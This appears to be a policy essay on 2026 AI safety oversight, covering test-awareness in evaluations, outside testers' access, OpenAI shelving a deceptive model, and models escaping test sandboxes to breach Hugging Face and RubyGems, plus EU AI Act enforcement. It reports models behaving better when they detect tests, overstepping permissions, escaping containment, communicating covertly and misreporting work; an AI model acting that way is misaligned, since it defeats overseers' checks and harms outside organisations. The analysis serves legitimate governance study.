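Some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. A system card can therefore report every result correctly and still mislead readers about how the model behaves in ordinary use. A model can develop this behaviour without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to lower their emissions during tests.

In a hypothetical example, a model breaks its instructions in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks. It recognises 80 per cent of tests and follows its instructions in all of those, so testers see violations in only 1 per cent of tests. The next version breaks its instructions just as often in ordinary tasks but recognises 96 per cent of tests. Testers now see violations in 0.2 per cent of tests, and the developer, in good faith, reports a fivefold improvement.

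Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, after a case in which it tried to get a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations have a similar disagreement over whether this was because training had improved or because the newer models were more aware of being tested. Better scores alone can't settle the matter, since either would produce them.

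Developers acknowledge in their documents that models may recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. In OpenAI's framework, a model in the lowest tier for loss of control can recognise a test if prompted to, and one in the second tier can reliably evade many methods of evaluation. Taken literally, these definitions make the tiers hard to apply, because a second-tier model could also hide that it belonged in that tier.

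Monitoring models in ordinary use avoids part of the problem, because the model has no test to recognise. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The monitoring records could show whether a model breaks its instructions more often in ordinary use than in tests. If outsiders could see these records, they would be better evidence of conduct than a system card.

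### Outside testers and the UK's AI Security Institute

OpenAI's framework states that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts when it assesses a model. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have often given outside testers early access, but the companies choose the testers, what they can access and for how long.

Before the release of Mythos 5.1, the evaluator METR (2026) assessed one risk: how far the model could speed up AI research. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had 10 business days to run a few of its own tests, and it could read the model's reasoning. METR did the work without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

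This arrangement has only some of the features that made Gujarat's audits more truthful. METR was unpaid, so it had no fee to lose by reporting bad news, unlike the auditors whom the factories paid. But it depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access to the next model, nobody assigned it to the job, and no second tester rechecked a sample of the 212 scores. METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment, which is reassuring only to the extent that the two used different evidence.

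The UK institute could have provided a more independent check, but it didn't get Mythos 5.1 before release. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release tests. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test those either. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had cited its work with the institute as an example of responsible practice in its statement on the EU's rules.

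Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them, which gave the companies a reason unrelated to avoiding scrutiny. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

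The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had since reversed the request and that developers could again share models with the institute early (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither the White House nor the companies had responded to requests for comment at the time.

The episode is better evidence that voluntary testing is fragile than that developers break their promises, since a government asked them not to share. The institute had no legal right to the models, so it had no legal recourse when access stopped. The EU's AI Office does have such a right once a model is on the European market. A few days after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Martino Lena objects that both decisions were the company's to make, for reasons outsiders can't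 verify, and that the public was lucky the second one favoured safety.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that these documents are more than paperwork. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October but confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not. In the same article, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

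The model was due to power ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the company gave up something valuable by shelving it. The decision also protected people in every country, since nobody got the model. But it doesn't prove that European law was responsible.

Regulation could have contributed. OpenAI had signed the Code, whose safety chapter can stop a release, and the Commission had been able to fine the company since August. But the tiers in OpenAI's regulatory framework mostly describe what a model can do, and the company calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Jain objected to how the model tended to behave compared with the previous version. The framework does not require a new model to be at least as honest as the last one.

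OpenAI's own standards better explain its decision to scrap Astra 6.1. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and notes that OpenAI had recently paused work on other models over similar worries. The release of GPT-6 Astra may also have limited the company's options. OpenAI had named alignment as its main safeguard when that model's reasoning became harder to monitor, so it would have struggled to justify releasing a successor that did worse on alignment tests.

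OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the tool back, because a coding tool that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work harms paying customers. The company was under unusual scrutiny after the July incident, and in June the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A bad release could have hurt OpenAI more than a delay. These motives are hard to separate from the firm's own policy, because a company writes its safety standards partly to protect its business.

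On this evidence, OpenAI's policy and commercial interests explain the decision better than the AI Act does, though the Act may have made managers more cautious. It would be more telling if a developer shelved a model that its customers liked and that endangered only other people. It is also unclear how often developers release models after similar results. Outsiders learned of the GPT-6.1 decision because the Wall Street Journal reported it and OpenAI confirmed it, but a company that released a model with equally poor scores would have little reason to publicize them.

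On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents the safety case, the kind of document the Nimrod aircraft had, as a long-term goal. The company concedes that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Its later *Managing frontier AI risk* describes testing models' alignment before staff use them and reports that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

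Jackson gives OpenAI credit for shelving GPT-6.1 but argues that a private company shouldn't make that decision. Both the tests that stopped the model and the standard it failed were OpenAI's own. If a competitor's model were about to take its customers, OpenAI could lower that standard, and outsiders might not find out until after the release.

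## Incident reports and the first enforcement of the AI Act

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into outside organisations' computer systems while their developers were training or testing them. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice. The incidents provide evidence of conduct and some outcomes, which a safety framework can't. But most of the details come from the companies, and a few cases aren't enough to measure a law's effect.

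### Tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, mainly to look for answers to the test. They obtained some private data there and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

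OpenAI had missed early signs. In late May one of its teams noticed a model communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant what the team had seen was, and the tests resumed after repairs. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its models to a break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

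The tests also ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. Testers have a good reason to remove some safeguards, because they want to know what a model can do without them, but that reason doesn't apply to monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

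OpenAI's safeguards were therefore strongest on the products that the AI Act clearly covers and weakest in internal tests, where the Act's reach is disputed. This pattern would fit a firm that takes costly precautions only where a law requires them, but OpenAI may have expected more danger from the public's use of its models than from its own tests.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the models with internet access.

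Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had apparently taken these systems to be part of the exercise. Some of OpenAI's models, by contrast, wrote in their reasoning that they probably lacked permission but carried on, while others refused to take part.

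### The incident OpenAI did not report

In September, outside researchers linked OpenAI to an earlier attack on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. The attack came two months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems closed sign-ups on 12 May, reopened them four days later and deleted over 500 malicious files. OpenAI confirmed that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had used the site. It said the agents had used it to reach the internet for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

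The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in, but not a separate incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv suggests the company may be interpreting the reporting requirement narrowly.

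Whether OpenAI broke the law is unclear, because the Act doesn't settle how serious an incident must be before a firm has to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported but that future incidents might not. California's threshold for mandatory reporting is higher. State officials said the break-in did not meet it, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

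The researchers also wrote that OpenAI had not told RubyGems that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations if that is true. OpenAI may have been unable to find the attack in its own logs, even after two similar incidents, or it may have known about the attack and kept quiet.

A fine for failing to report would discourage a company from keeping quiet, but it could make poor monitoring worse. A developer that risks a fine for every incident it finds and reports late has a reason to search its logs less carefully, as Coglianese and Lazer's work on planning rules would predict. GovAI recommends that governments test legal protections for firms that report early and candidly. It also recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses and incidents during training, and requiring independent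 investigations of the worst cases. The EU doesn't require such investigations. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, but only because OpenAI let them.

### What the AI Office has done

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, about one provider per member of the unit.

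| Date in 2026 | What the companies did | What the AI Office did |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some tests | Had no enforcement powers yet |
| 2 August | | Gained its powers |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks | |
| 24 August | | Sent its first requests for information |
| 20 September | OpenAI paused training again after another escape | |
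| October | OpenAI described new offline training environments | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents |
| November | OpenAI described its halt system and safety cases | Asked both companies for more details |
| Early December | | Was assessing their replies |

The August requests covered how providers protect their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to be ready. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models.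 These channels may matter more than the size of its staff, since outsiders uncovered the RubyGems attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By late November it had asked for more. According to Uuk, the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

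The theory of symbolic compliance predicts that regulators will accept a firm's own documents as proof of good conduct. The AI Office did not accept them in this case, which counts modestly against the theory. But the Office responded by asking for more documents, and the Commission has announced no model tests or penalties. The requests also followed incidents that made headlines worldwide, so they are weak evidence of how closely the Office would read the files of a company with no public scandal.

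On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Does the Act reach a model that nobody can buy?

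The first obstacle to any penalty is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers think the exemption covers these incidents because they happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. On this view, a model is not a product unless it goes on sale, regardless of what it does in the laboratory.

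The Commission responds that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". According to Faisal, its officials also argue that the exemption no longer applies once a test has effects outside the laboratory. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

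Much depends on whether the duty applies to each model or to how a company manages risk. Suppose a developer sells one model in Europe and a second, unreleased model escapes from a test. If the duty applies to each model separately, the developer has broken no rule with the second one. If the developer must instead show that it controls the risks of all its advanced models, the escape is evidence that its controls failed, even if the developer later deletes the model.

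The exemption covers only testing before release, so its wording favours the companies where the model was purely internal. The Commission has a stronger case where the model was already on sale when the tests took place. Both cases seem to involve both kinds of model. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face incident alongside OpenAI's internal model, and according to Faisal, Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as an unreleased model. Part of the dispute could therefore depend on the exact release and test dates.

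Even if the Commission is right about the duty, its strongest remedies suit products already on the market. A recall, for example, achieves little against a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares that a provider could also say it had fixed the problem or moved on to a different model. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which precautions they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a provider has solved its safety problems. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories. This would let the EU observe tests before anything went wrong.

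The dispute matters outside Europe too, because Hugging Face and RubyGems have users around the world. If the Act doesn't cover internal tests, developers have no European rule on containment to extend to their laboratories elsewhere. If it does, a developer that improves a model's containment reduces the danger to people in every country, because an escaped model can reach computers abroad.

### What the developers changed, and why

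Several developers have changed how they work since July. The table lists what happened shortly before each change and the cause this suggests.

| Change | What came before | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped tests in July and then paused some training | Its own security alert on 19 July | The incident |
| Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July | OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | Publicity about OpenAI, and what Anthropic found in its own records |
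| OpenAI announced a framework for reporting incidents on 16 September | The RubyGems revelations, and a warning from the Commission | Publicity, perhaps with the law |
| OpenAI took frontier training and testing offline | The AI Office's August questions, then another escape on 20 September | The incident, perhaps with the law |
| OpenAI built a faster halt system | The failure of its stop mechanism in that escape | The incident |
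| OpenAI introduced safety cases | All of these events | Unclear |

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, a day before it connected its models to Hugging Face and two days before it told the public. The models had caused an outage in OpenAI's own systems and taken control of one of its clusters, so the company had an obvious interest in stopping them. Neither bad publicity nor an EU fine can explain that first step. An escaped model is like the unguarded saw in the American inspection studies in that the firm itself suffers some of the harm.

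The later pause is harder to explain. OpenAI did not cite the AI Act as a reason when it announced the pause on 18 August, and the first formal requests from Brussels came six days later. But OpenAI had known for two years that enforcement would begin on 2 August, and it had already reported the incident to the AI Office. It might have acted early to avoid more difficult dealings with its regulator.

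American authorities were also applying pressure. *The Great Misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in. In their letter, they warned of "an imminent risk of substantial harm". Lawsuits could follow, so even a change made for legal reasons need not have been a response to European law.

OpenAI and Anthropic reacted differently, although both were subject to the Act and had signed the Code, which suggests that the Act was not the main cause of OpenAI's pause. Anthropic argued that its existing guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, the companies' incidents differed in severity, and the same law can reasonably require more of a firm with a bigger problem.

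The new safeguards take substantial computing power, which is evidence that they are more than paperwork. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in tests or in training by trial and error. It estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company also expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

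Those safeguards were not enough. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment and OpenAI's stop mechanism failed. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. When the model escaped, OpenAI had been subject to the AI Office's enforcement powers for seven weeks and had received a request for information that covered security.

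Afterwards OpenAI ended live internet access in frontier training. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline environment that OpenAI attacked with its strongest models. The attacks found new routes to the internet and new ways for models to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. This is better evidence than a written policy because it reports attempts to break the safeguard, including some that succeeded. However, OpenAI was testing its own system, and nobody has described an outside tester repeating the test.

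In its first requests, sent about four weeks before the escape, the AI Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin's account of remarks by the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. That question may have encouraged the redesign, but the escape is more likely the main cause, because OpenAI stopped training after the escape, not after the request.

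The halt system has a more direct explanation, which is that the earlier mechanism had just failed when it was needed. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A bill in the US Congress would also require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*. The bill may have added to the pressure, but the failure was reason enough for OpenAI to build a better system.

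Outside pressure probably mattered most for the reporting framework. OpenAI published it five days after researchers revealed the RubyGems attack, and earlier in September the Commission had urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. The framework is meant to speed up reporting inside the company and could help staff spot warnings like the one they missed in May. But only later incidents can show whether OpenAI follows this procedure when a report would be embarrassing.

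OpenAI's safety cases could have come from any of these pressures. OpenAI wants them to cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misaligned behaviour, the areas in which it had just failed. While regulators were questioning it, OpenAI called for such documents to be compulsory, perhaps partly to influence what they would require. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The safety case could affect conduct if reviewers can refuse approval, but if they always approve, it could become mere paperwork, as the Nimrod safety case did.

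The timing suggests that the incidents were the main cause of the most expensive changes, and publicity helps explain how quickly companies searched their records and disclosed what they found. The law may have had a larger effect than the timing implies, because the Code had already committed these companies to reassess risks after serious incidents. A record of their internal discussions would help separate the causes. The Commission could ask for one, but companies would have a reason to credit European law, since doing so would flatter their regulator.

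### Why incidents among signatories do not show that the rules failed

Three companies that signed the Code let models into other organisations' systems, so signing it is not enough to keep a model contained. The Code may still have made escapes rarer, but the incidents can't show whether it did, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

Meta is the closest thing to a comparison case because it refused to sign. It also disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Rep. Lieu's website. But the AI Act binds Meta too. Meta also differs from the signatories in its models, staff and number of dangerous tests, and four companies are far too few to control for those differences.

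As with workplace injuries, the number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic found its three by searching 141,006 test runs, about one incident per 47,000 runs. Had it not searched, the public count would have been zero and Anthropic would have looked safer. OpenAI improved its monitoring during its own investigation and by 1 October had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems, according to Faisal. Some of the rise in reported incidents during 2026 must come from better searching, although models may also have escaped more often.

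Developers are also running more capable models on more tasks, so the number of incidents can rise even if a rule makes each test safer. In a hypothetical example, a developer has four escapes in 100,000 tests one year, or one in 25,000. The next year, a new rule halves the rate to one in 50,000, but the developer runs 400,000 tests and has eight escapes.

The May and July incidents also happened before the Commission could enforce anything. They are evidence of what companies do when their duties carry no immediate penalty, and the inspection model predicts that they will choose inexpensive measures. The September escape happened after enforcement began, but only four weeks after the first requests went out, and OpenAI had not yet replaced its failed containment.

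To learn whether the rules reduce escapes, the AI Office would need to know how many incidents each developer finds, how many tests it runs, how many of those tests it monitors, and how thoroughly it searches the records. The Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for the number of incidents, which means little without the other information.
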